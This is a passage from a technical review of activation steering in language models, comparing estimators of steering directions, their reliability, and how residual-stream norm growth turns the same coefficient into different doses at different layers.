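Higher agreement and higher separability both correlated with larger steering effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way, and these correlations were statistically significant. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) also reports that agreement predicts both outcomes. On the six most steerable datasets, steering raised the logit difference by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, depending on the prompt format, and moved 9.5–22.5% of the questions the wrong way. On the six least steerable datasets, it moved about half the questions the wrong way.

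The dose probably accounts for part of the correlation with effect size. Braun used a coefficient of 1 by default and did not rescale the vectors. Single differences were of broadly similar length across datasets, but averaging cancelled more of them where they disagreed in direction, which left a shorter vector. Datasets with high agreement therefore also received a larger displacement, about twice as large if the ratios were 2 and 4. Dose is a weaker explanation for the share of questions that moved the wrong way, because a larger dose makes each effect bigger without changing its sign, as long as the effects are roughly linear.

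*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach with a wider set of measures, covering alignment between pairs, signal-to-noise ratios and the shape of the activation clouds. It also uses artificial data in which the true direction of a feature is known. On that data, the measures strongly tracked how close the recovered direction came to the true one.

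But agreement can also rise because the positive and negative texts consistently differ in something other than the trait. If every positive text is longer than its negative twin, for example, the difference vectors of individual pairs agree more closely, even as their mean points further from the trait direction. This may be why Braun's instructions and worked examples raised agreement. Low agreement is therefore a useful warning, but high agreement doesn't show that the vector represents the intended trait.

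On the less steerable datasets, positive and negative activations overlapped along the mean difference, but trained classifiers separated them almost completely. One of these classifiers, linear discriminant analysis, corrects the mean difference for the covariance of the activations. The separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Braun plotted the same 1,000 activations he had trained the classifiers on. Each activation has 4,096 entries, and with that many dimensions a linear classifier can usually separate 1,000 points even if their labels are random.

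### Contrasts built from lists of clues

Wang and colleagues try to remove nuisance differences when they construct the texts. Each prompt lists clues to a word, as in a word-guessing game. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", they might use the clues "money, finance, teller, account" in the positive prompt and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" in the negative prompt. The shared clues keep the topic the same, and the two lists have the same format and nearly the same length. The vector is the mean difference at the last token.

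For each pair of words, GPT-4o generated 500 pairs of lists, of which about 130 passed all four filters. One filter removed lists that gave away the answer or used vague clues such as "thing", and pairs whose lists differed in length by more than two tokens. Another had GPT-4o check whether the clues fitted and the lists were balanced. A third required that a linear classifier could tell positive from negative lists using the model's activations, and the last removed near-duplicates.

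Wang and colleagues tested the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B on unfinished sentences that suited the target word. GPT-4o scored the continuations from 0 to 2 for how clearly they shifted towards the target. The average was 1.28 with all four filters, 1.18 without the first and 1.11 without the second. Dropping the classifier filter lowered the average most, to 0.84. That filter ensures that the model distinguishes the lists, but the model could still be distinguishing them by an irrelevant difference.

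The choice of negative word also affected the vector. For the targets examined, vectors from different source words to the same target had cosines of only about 0.3–0.4. Averaging the vectors from five source words raised the score from 1.28 to 1.46, and the averaged vector also worked to some extent on related words left out of the average.

They then applied the method to refusal and honesty, choosing three unwanted behaviours for each by hand. For comparison, they built vectors by Contrastive Activation Addition from multiple-choice questions. Steering should raise the score on relevant prompts, such as harmful requests or misleading claims, and leave it low on harmless requests and reasonable opinions:

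| Vector | Refusal, relevant prompts | Refusal, other prompts | Honesty, relevant prompts | Honesty, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Multiple-choice pairs | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Lists of clues | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

The clue-based vectors scored higher than the multiple-choice vectors on the relevant prompts and lower on the others. This suggests a better direction, because a smaller dose alone would normally lower both scores. A smaller dose could still explain the result if the multiple-choice vectors were strong enough to damage the text. That is possible, since they raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by about 1.4 times as much as the clue-based vectors. Wang and colleagues call these behavioural results preliminary.

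## Other ways to estimate the direction: principal components, classifiers and covariance correction

On Braun's less steerable datasets, the positive and negative activations overlapped along the mean difference, but trained classifiers separated them. A classifier's direction might therefore also steer better. Some steering methods use such a direction, and others use principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Unlike the mean difference, which depends only on the two means, these directions also depend on how the activations spread around the means.

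### Definitions

As before, h is an activation and d is the difference within a matched pair. Σ_w is the within-class covariance, the average of Σ₊ and Σ₋ when the two sets are equally large.

| Estimator | Definition | Sign and length |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | v = μ₊ − μ₋ | Both come from the data |
| First principal component of the differences | The unit vector w along which w·d varies most | Arbitrary sign, length 1 |
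| First principal component of the activations | The unit vector w along which w·h varies most, over both sets | Arbitrary sign, length 1 |
| Logistic classifier | The weights w that best predict the label from w·h, by average log-probability | Points to the positives, length depends on training |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Σ_w⁻¹v | Points to the positives, length not comparable with v |

Using the first principal component of the differences comes from representation engineering, and it is the default in the software toolkit described in *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025). The *Dialz* formula maximises the average square of w·d without first subtracting the mean, while Im and Li describe maximising the variance around the mean. If every pair differed by exactly v, for example, the uncentred version would recover the direction of v, but the centred version would be undefined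 because the differences would not vary.

A principal component w has no natural sign because w and −w capture the same variance. The experimenter has to choose one, for instance the one that has a positive dot product with the mean difference. The component's length is 1 by convention and doesn't indicate the distance between the two sets.

A classifier's weights have a meaningful sign, but their length depends on the training procedure. Im and Li show that if the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent makes them equal to the mean difference times a quarter of the learning rate. Later steps change both direction and length. If a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, the weights keep growing throughout training unless a penalty limits them.

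Multiplying every activation by ten makes the mean difference v ten times longer but the discriminant Σ_w⁻¹v ten times shorter, so the discriminant's length cannot be used as a dose.

### A two-dimensional case

Suppose activations have only two entries, and the mean difference is (4, 2). Within each class, the entries are uncorrelated and normally distributed, with variance 4 in the first and 100 in the second. Most of the variance is therefore in the second entry, where the class means differ less.

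Linear discriminant analysis divides each entry of v by the variance along that axis, which gives (1, 0.02). A logistic classifier trained on unlimited data gives the same direction if the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance. The principal components point almost along the second axis. The table gives each direction's AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

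| Direction | Angle from the first axis | Cosine with v | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 27° | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Discriminant or logistic classifier | 1° | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| First component of the activations | 89° | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| First component of the differences, unrelated texts, centred | 90° | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Good matching can make the last estimator work in its uncentred form. If the pairs share most of their variation, so that their differences vary by only 2 in each entry, the uncentred component has exactly the direction of v. The centred component could then point in any direction, because the variance is the same in every direction.

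### Detecting a concept and causing it

The discriminant is the best detector in this example, but a good detector may put weight on entries unrelated to the concept. Suppose the classes differ only in the first entry, so v = (1, 0), and the noise in the two entries has variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The discriminant is then proportional to (1, −0.9). The negative weight on the second entry improves detection by cancelling noise in the first. But steering with these weights also lowers the second entry, even though the classes don't differ there.

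Steering with a detector can still be reasonable. If the model's later layers read the concept with the same weights as the detector, then the shortest displacement that changes their reading by a given amount is along those weights. The best steering direction therefore depends on the gain, which the classes' means and covariances do not determine.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a family of unit directions proportional to

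(Σ_w + λI)⁻¹v

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. A large λ swamps the covariance and leaves the direction of v. As λ approaches zero, the direction approaches the discriminant, provided that Σ_w has an inverse. It had none in their experiments, because they had fewer examples than dimensions. The small-λ end was then the part of v along which the training examples of one class do not vary at all. That is a property of the sample and differs from the true discriminant.

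The two ends coincide when v is an eigenvector of Σ_w, meaning that it lies along one of the axes of the within-class cloud. Bodin and colleagues relied on the same condition for their least-displacement result. The condition always holds when the variance is equal in every direction, and Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that the mean difference is then the optimal discriminant. They add that the two directions stay closely aligned if κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance after adding λ to both, is bounded. By Kantorovich's inequality, the cosine between them is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.8 at κ = 4 but only about 0.2 at κ = 100.

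### The experiment along the family

Sadeghi and Becker used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer a little before the middle. The concepts were truthfulness, from the TruthfulQA questions, and sentiment, from 2,000 Yelp reviews. They computed 13 directions between the ends, plus the mean difference, and expressed λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. They measured detection by AUROC on held-out texts. They measured steering by the rise in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one for truthfulness, and in the log-odds of positive words over negative ones for sentiment.

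To compare doses, they held the side effect constant. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much each push changed the next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences, and compared steering effects at the same small divergence. The mean difference reached this divergence at a relative dose of 0.1 (0.01 in Gemma). Equal side effects on neutral text do not guarantee equal disruption on the task, but matching them prevents a direction from appearing better only because it disturbs the model more.

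Each range in the table covers the values of λ that were indistinguishable from the best one in the data. The last three columns give steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. For the last two columns, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best λ on one half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other half.

| Concept and model | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at the chosen λ | Same, matched texts |
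|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

In all six cases, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the direction that detected best. The best detectors had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. Gemma's mean difference barely beat chance at detecting either concept, yet it steered both. The best steering direction was also closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of concept, model and layer, though in four of those the ranges for steering and detection overlapped. The best steering direction stayed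 at 3τ or beyond when the effects were measured at a quarter to four times the chosen side effect.

The size of an intermediate direction's gain over the mean difference is less certain. In the main experiment, the detector read up to 120 words of a review, while steering acted on its first 24 words and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the gain for sentiment disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The figure of 1.87 for truthfulness in Gemma arose mainly because the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19.

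A simple model explains most of the pattern. It assumes that only the part of the push along v changes the behaviour, so a direction's effect is proportional to its cosine with v times the displacement that the side-effect limit allows. Near the detection optimum, the cosine was 0.25–0.46, and the limit allowed only 1.3–1.5 times as much displacement as for v. For truthfulness in Llama at 10τ, the model predicts 0.74 of the mean difference's effect, which matches the measured value. At τ it predicts 0.38 against a measured 0.21, and in Gemma its predictions are mostly too low. Sadeghi and Becker attribute the low predictions in Gemma to a large part of v that neither detects nor steers but lowers every other direction's cosine with v.

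The two roles separated less clearly for a third concept, having no correct answer available. The experiment computed a direction for it by asking the models obscure factual questions. Steering along the mean difference turned 18–44% of uncertain errors into "I don't know", but only 2–5% of confident ones. The detector's direction produced about as many abstentions as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, and fewer in Llama.

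Detectors and steering vectors also transfer differently from one model to another through a linear map. A steering vector is a displacement, so the map applies to it directly. A detector is a set of weights on activations, so it needs the transpose of the map from the target model back to the source model. For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred detectors kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC, and transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of its steering effect. These percentages measure different things, and some of the steering loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral texts.

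### Im and Li's comparison and its doses

Im and Li compared four estimators at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that shows the behaviour after steering towards it.

| Behaviour | Mean difference | Component of differences | Component of activations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
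| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9 | 46.7 | 46.9 | 41.7 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 79.5 |
| One-boxing (a choice in Newcomb's problem) | 65.1 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
| Refusal | 87.5 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 79.2 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 40.3 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 43.1 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 55.8 |

The mean difference did best in every row, and it also produced the lowest probabilities for all seven behaviours when Im and Li steered in the opposite direction. They take this as support for their theorem on squared distance. They used the same layer for every method and tuned each method's multiplier separately. This controls for a lot, but all the methods shared the same range of multipliers, 0.5 to 3, even though the vectors had different lengths.

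The principal components had length 1, so their displacements ranged from 0.5 to 3. If the mean difference had length L, its displacements ranged from 0.5L to 3L. The two ranges are the same only if L = 1, and if L is greater than 6, the smallest displacement for the mean difference was larger than the largest for a principal component. Im and Li's tables list neither the lengths nor the unsteered scores, so we cannot tell from them whether the displacements were comparable.

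Steering with either principal component seems to have had little effect on most behaviours. The two components are different vectors, but their scores in the table never differ by more than half a percentage point. For refusal, the component of the differences gave 63.0% with its chosen negative multiplier and 64.5% with its positive one, whereas the mean difference went from 23.3% to 87.5%. Negative steering did lower the coordination score to 24.3%, so the dose was not negligible for every behaviour. A reversed sign cannot explain the weak results, because both components scored higher with positive multipliers than with negative ones on every behaviour.

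Im and Li also have evidence that does not depend on dose. When they projected the corrigibility activations onto each vector, the mean difference and the classifier separated the two classes, while the principal components were almost orthogonal to the direction that separates them. This supports their account of why principal components fail, at least for that behaviour. The shorter vectors may still explain much of the large gaps in the table.

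The classifier had a different disadvantage, its shorter steering vector. Im and Li rescaled its weight vector to length s, the standard deviation of the activations along it. Let g be the distance between the class means along this direction. With classes of equal size, s² is the within-class variance plus g²/4, so s is at least g/2 and a multiplier of 2 is always enough to close the gap along this direction. But g is only ‖v‖ times the cosine between this direction and the mean difference v. With no within-class variance along this direction and a cosine of 0.4, s is 0.2‖v‖, so the largest multiplier, 3, shifts activations by 0.6‖v‖, compared with 3‖v‖ for the mean difference. Im and Li attribute the classifier's weaker results to its shorter length.

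Two of their other results fit this explanation. On questions that the unsteered model already answered in line with the behaviour, the mean difference backfired, but the classifier raised the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 1.4 to 12.4 points. A gentler push is less likely to overshoot. For open-ended answers, they measured the difference in GPT-4's ratings between multipliers of 1 and −1, which again gave the two methods displacements of different sizes. The mean difference produced the larger difference in ratings on four behaviours and the classifier on the other three, including corrigibility (7.58 points against 2.28).

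### An estimator that uses several covariances

Covariance can also help to remove nuisance differences instead of improving detection. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start from several classes of text, such as six emotions. The target's initial vector is its mean μ_t minus μ_G, the average of all the class means. For each class they then compute a scatter matrix S, the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ, which includes both the variation within the class and its distance from μ_G. The next step is to find the k leading eigenvectors of

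A = S_t − r × (average S of the other classes)

where r sets the penalty for directions in which the other classes vary. Projecting μ_t − μ_G onto these eigenvectors gives the steering vector.

To test the idea with topic as the nuisance, they took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and built one training set with balanced topics and another in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. Without the projection, the imbalance reduced the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction. With the projection, the score fell by only 12%, to 0.543, and the cosine was 0.07. The method needed no topic labels, but it did need other classes that varied along the topic direction. If a nuisance such as bullet points occurs only in the target's texts, the matrix A rewards that direction as well.

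The main comparison covers three models and four sets of tasks. Every method used the same grid of strengths, scaled to each token's activation, and Xenos and colleagues chose the strength that worked best while keeping the text fluent and relevant. The results for Gemma-2-9B were as follows, with AxBench scored from 0 to 2 and the rest from 0 to 100:

| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
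|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean difference | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Principal component | 79.9 | 0.44 | 75.8 | 78.4 |
| Contrastive covariance, k = 32 and r = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Contrastive covariance, k and r tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

The tuned method beat every other steering method in all 12 combinations of model and task, and 23 human raters ranked the methods in the same order as the automated judge. Part of the advantage comes from tuning k and r for each concept. When both were fixed, the method fell slightly behind the mean difference on personality in Gemma but kept most of its lead elsewhere.

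The principal component trailed the mean difference by at most five points here, a much smaller gap than Im and Li found. This version was computed from the positive activations minus the negative mean, without centring, so it partly contains the mean difference. The models and tasks also differ from Im and Li's. Even so, the result is what one would expect if unequal displacements caused much of the gap in their table.

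When there are only two classes, their means are equally far from μ_G in opposite directions, so their contributions to A cancel at r = 1 and only the difference between the two covariances remains. On a dataset of truthful and untruthful answers, the method would keep the directions in which truthful answers vary more than untruthful ones, whether or not the means differ there. The explanation that the planted-topic experiment supports therefore doesn't account for the method's high score on TruthfulQA.

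### Whether behaviour singles out one direction

So far, the comparisons assume that some direction is best. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many directions have the same effect, so successful steering cannot show that a particular vector represents a concept. Besides assuming prompts varied enough to bring out the trait, the argument runs:

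1. The model is smooth enough that a small push αv changes the logits by about αJv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the residual stream.
2. J is not zero, so steering can have some effect.
3. The rank of J is smaller than the number of entries in the stream, so there is a non-zero vector n with Jn = 0.
4. Then J(v + n) = Jv. Adding any multiple of n gives another vector with the same first-order effect.

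The last step is algebra, but the third needs evidence. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary, far more rows than the stream has entries, so its shape doesn't force its rank to be low. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the rank from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts. That covariance shows where activations vary but doesn't directly measure which changes affect the logits, as they partly concede. It would also look low-rank for any model, because 200 activations vary in at most 199 directions. For Llama, that leaves at least 95% of the 4,096 dimensions showing no variation.

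J also changes from prompt to prompt, while their definition of equivalence requires two vectors to have the same effect on all prompts. After the last layer, for example, lengthening the residual stream hardly affects the logits, because the model normalises the stream before computing them. The stream's own direction is therefore almost a null direction, but that direction differs between prompts. The proof needs a single vector that J maps to zero for every prompt, and they don't show that one exists.

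Their main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with mean differences from 50 pairs for each of five traits. They added a random unit vector perpendicular to v and compared the resulting texts with those from v alone. Automated classifiers scored the texts for the trait. The difference in mean score divided by the standard deviation (Cohen's d) averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen over ten random vectors per trait. They treat anything below 0.2 as negligible.

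The size of the perturbation weakens this result. Sadeghi and Becker measured a typical residual-stream length of about 10 in the same Llama model, two layers earlier, so a random unit vector at coefficient 1 is a relative dose of about 0.1. Venkatesh and Kurapath do not state the length of v. The perturbation would have turned the steering vector by only 14° if v had length 4, and by 45° if it had length 1. Raising the coefficient to 3, as they did in a further test, scales v and the perturbation equally and leaves the angle unchanged. Anderson and colleagues had already found that steering tolerates some rotation.

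A separate test of the logits used perpendicular vectors as long as v. Adding one changed the logits by 54–105% as much as v had. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise the change from adding the perpendicular vector to v, divided by the change from replacing v with a random vector of the same length. This ratio is 0.47–0.73. But replacing v removes one vector's effect and adds another's. If the two effects on the logits are equally large and unrelated, the ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71, even without a null space. The five values for Qwen are close to this, between 0.67 and 0.73.

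Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the mean difference with a principal component. In Llama, the two sentiment vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet Cohen's d between their outputs was 0.19. They interpret this as two nearly opposite vectors having equivalent effects. Another explanation is that neither vector changed the sentiment score much at that dose, and their tables give no effect size for either vector against the unsteered model. In a test that also covered other topics and genres, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. They attribute this to the higher variance of the classifier scores, but higher variance makes Cohen's d smaller for the same difference in means.

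The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim, that different directions can steer about equally well and the effect on one set of prompts cannot identify which of them is the concept's direction. Some of Braun's vectors were almost perpendicular to each other yet steered about equally well on average, and several neighbouring directions in Sadeghi and Becker's family steered as well as the best one.

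## Why the same coefficient is a different dose at each layer

Steering adds the chosen direction to a residual stream vector whose norm depends on the layer, the model and the token.

### How the length varies

The length of the residual stream vector usually grows with depth. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that in GPT-2-XL it increases by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to a factor of 4.9. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compares five layers per model, excluding the last few, and finds that the mean length grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. The rise can be abrupt. In a 2-billion-parameter model, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives a length of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. However, Heimersheim and Turner were surprised to see the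 length fall in some EleutherAI models.

The stream's length also differs between models at comparable depths. At each of the five layers, the stream was 4.8 to 20.1 times as long in GPT-J and Pythia as in Llama. A displacement as long as Llama's stream would therefore be only 5–21% of the stream's length in the other two. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also reports that the length grows with model size.

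Within a single layer, a few tokens can have far longer activations than the rest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, attribute this to massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of the residual stream. One or two early blocks add them, the stream carries them through most of the network, and late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, they appear at layer 7 and disappear at the last two of its 36 layers. They usually occur at the first token or other tokens that carry little meaning. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), they reach about 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and an activation vector is at least as long as its largest entry.

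The mean can be a poor measure of the "typical length" in the definition of relative dose when one token's activation is much longer than the rest. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, the first with an activation of length 400 and the others with activations of length 20. The mean length is 39, so a displacement of 10 has a relative dose of 0.26 when measured against the mean, but 0.5 at nineteen of the tokens and 0.025 at the first.

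Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured activation lengths three quarters of the way through two models. Across all prompt tokens, the standard deviation of the length was 140% of the mean in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 479% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the last prompt token alone, it was 7–8%. They attribute most of the difference to the first few token positions.

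### Why the stream grows

Each layer adds its output f to the stream h, and the squared length of the sum is

‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖f‖² + 2h·f

The stream gets longer unless f points against h strongly enough for the last term to outweigh ‖f‖². Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, think this is unlikely to happen layer after layer in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers L layers that contribute independent vectors of length 1. The dot products average to zero, so the sum has a typical length of √L, compared with L if all the vectors pointed the same way.

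Neither rule gives exponential growth, which requires the contributions themselves to grow. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, a layer has to add a vector 30% as long as the stream if the vector is perpendicular to it, but only 4.5% as long if it is parallel. Heimersheim and Turner found that the contributions in GPT-2-XL were much too short to produce the growth if they were uncorrelated, so they must point partly along the existing stream.

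Later blocks produce longer output vectors even though normalisation gives every block an input of standard size. The weights partly explain this. In GPT-2-XL, the attention weights grew with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, and between layers 30 and 43 the feed-forward blocks produced steadily longer outputs even from random inputs of standard size.

Heimersheim and Turner also use normalisation in their favoured explanation for why training would produce such weights. A block receives no direct information about the stream's length, so it can't easily calculate how large a vector would cancel old content. It can more easily make the old content matter less by adding new content at a slightly larger scale. They present this as a guess, and note that training usually penalises large weights. But the learned weights in the normalisation steps often escape that penalty,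 and *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that these weights produce the large outputs.

Growth also depends on the architecture. Figliolia and Millidge built a model in which each layer mainly rotates the stream by a controlled amount, and found that the stream in ordinary models became up to 120 times as long as in theirs. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes other recent designs that limit growth, including one that replaces the plain sum of layer outputs with a learned combination.

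### What the next block receives

Let D be the number of entries in the stream and ĥ = h/‖h‖ its direction. Leaving aside the learned weights, which one can fold into the next matrix, RMS normalisation is

N(h) = √D · h/‖h‖

Now add a displacement δ along a unit direction u. To first order, the new length is ‖h‖ + δ(u·ĥ). Dividing h + δu by this length and keeping only terms proportional to δ gives

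N(h + δu) − N(h) ≈ √D · (δ/‖h‖) · [u − (u·ĥ)ĥ]

The expression in square brackets is the part of u perpendicular to h. The part along h only changes the stream's length, and normalisation removes that change. The change in the block's input is therefore proportional to the relative dose at that token, δ/‖h‖, and to the size of u's perpendicular part.

For larger displacements, the exact angle θ through which the stream turns is easier to use. If u has cosine c with h, then

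tan θ = δ√(1 − c²) / (‖h‖ + δc)

A displacement of 10 gives the following angles:

| Length of h | Relative dose | Angle if u is perpendicular to h | Angle if c = 0.5 | Angle if c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 26.6° | 19.1° | 30.0° |
| 100 | 0.1 | 5.7° | 4.7° | 5.2° |
| 400 | 0.025 | 1.4° | 1.2° | 1.3° |

A perpendicular displacement would have to be 50 or 200 to turn the longer streams by 26.6°. The last two columns also show that positive and negative coefficients of the same size can turn the stream by different angles. If the stream already points partly along u, pushing it further that way lengthens it, so it turns less.

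Aparin and Gaintseva turn the calculation around and derive the coefficient that gives an activation a chosen cosine, γ, with a unit steering direction:

α = ‖h‖ · [γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c]

If the stream starts out perpendicular to the direction, reaching a cosine of 0.5 requires a coefficient of 11.5 when the stream's length is 20 and 57.7 when it is 100. Vu and Nguyen (2025) conclude in *Angular Steering* that tuning such coefficients by hand is brittle because the stream grows. Xenos and colleagues scaled their coefficients to each token's activation for the same reason.

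The first-order formula fails at high doses. At a relative dose of 10, like that of Turner and colleagues' "Anger" vector, a perpendicular push turns the stream by 84°, and a larger coefficient can add at most another 6°.

### The direct part and the reaction

The relative dose describes what the next block receives, but part of the added vector reaches the output without passing through any block. Write h_out for the stream after the last layer. Because every block adds its output to the stream, the total change at the steered token is

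change in h_out = δu + (sum of the changes in the later blocks' outputs)

The first term is the direct part, which the stream carries to the end unchanged. The second is the change in the later blocks' outputs that results from their changed input. Attention copies information forward, so this change also reaches later tokens, whereas the direct part stays at the tokens where the program added it.

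For a given displacement, the direct part is the same whichever layer it enters at. Suppose the stream has length 20 at an early layer, 100 at a late one and 200 at the end, and u is perpendicular to it throughout:

| Injection | Displacement | Turn at the next block | Direct part as a share of final length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, displacement 10 | 10 | 26.6° | 5% |
| Late, displacement 10 | 10 | 5.7° | 5% |
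| Early, relative dose 0.5 | 10 | 26.6° | 5% |
| Late, relative dose 0.5 | 50 | 26.6° | 25% |

If the added vector has the same length at both layers, the direct part of its effect is equal, but it disturbs the next block much more at the early layer. Scaling the vector in proportion to the stream's norm equalises that disturbance but makes the direct part five times as large at the late layer. No choice of coefficients can equalise both if the stream grows with depth.

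Results from two papers are consistent with this explanation. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied the same coefficients at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and measured accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Large coefficients did the most damage in early layers, where the residual stream's norm is smallest. *Look Before You Steer* multiplied each coefficient by the residual stream's norm at the chosen layer, so that equal coefficients gave equal relative doses. With this scaling, steering failed completely at layer 24 of its 2-billion-parameter model, 92% of the way through, because the text became incoherent.

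*Look Before You Steer* attributes the failure to the length of the added vector, which at layer 24 is about 2.5 times its length at layer 22. A longer vector does not necessarily change the direction of a longer stream any more, but it does make the direct part 2.5 times as large at the output. This explanation does not cover the 9-billion-parameter model, where steering at 86% of the depth had too little effect for most features, which needed larger coefficients than the experiment had tried.

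### Equal relative doses with unequal effects

An early injection passes through more blocks than a late one, and each block can amplify or counteract it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a hypothesis that some components manage the stream's memory by removing information that earlier components stored there. The late blocks that cancel massive activations are a clear example. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that the way layers' contributions align with the stream changes abruptly halfway through Llama 3.1 70B. The network may therefore respond quite differently to injections before and after that point.

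Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared layers at a fixed relative dose of 0.20, using seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj steered towards one behaviour and measured the change in each of the other six, at seven depths between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the model. The average change in probability was about 0.036 at 42% of the depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths, so the same relative dose had two to six times as much effect at 42% as at the others.

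These are side effects on other behaviours, and Raj computed a new vector at each layer, so the gain along one fixed direction may vary less. The results still show that the same relative dose can have different effects at different layers.

In Raj's experiments, steering worked best at layers 11–16 in the three models with 32 layers, but at layers 17–19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. Raj takes this to separate where steering works from how strong it is. But the search multiplied coefficients from −2 to 2 by the average length of the behaviour vectors at each layer, so layers whose vectors were long relative to the residual stream received a larger relative dose, which may have favoured them in the search.

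The gain also varies with the prompt. Tan and colleagues found that a vector which raised the logit of the trait's answer on some questions lowered it on others. Differences in the norm of the residual stream can't explain this, because to first order they change only the size of an effect, not its sign. The later blocks must therefore have responded differently to the same vector on different questions. These blocks are nonlinear, so the same change in input can activate a neuron in one context and leave it inactive in another.

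Even with the same gain on every prompt, the change in probability would vary. Suppose steering always raises the log-odds of an answer by 2, which multiplies the odds by 7.4:

| Probability before steering | Probability after steering | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 5.9 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 38.1 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that even in their simplified model, where the gain is the same for every prompt, the coefficient at which a token's probability peaks differs between prompts. They suggest choosing the coefficient separately for each prompt.

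### Three quantities behind one coefficient

For small doses, the change in a logit is the displacement times the gain, which already includes the division by ‖h‖. Writing the gain as k/‖h‖ makes that division explicit:

change in logit ≈ α × ‖v‖ × (1/‖h‖) × k

Here k is the effect per unit of relative dose. A coefficient reported alone leaves out the length of the vector, the length of the activation and this remaining sensitivity. Suppose they differ as follows between two layers:

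| Quantity | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, α | 2 | 2 |
| Length of v | 3 | 12 |
| Displacement | 6 | 24 |
| Length of h | 20 | 100 |
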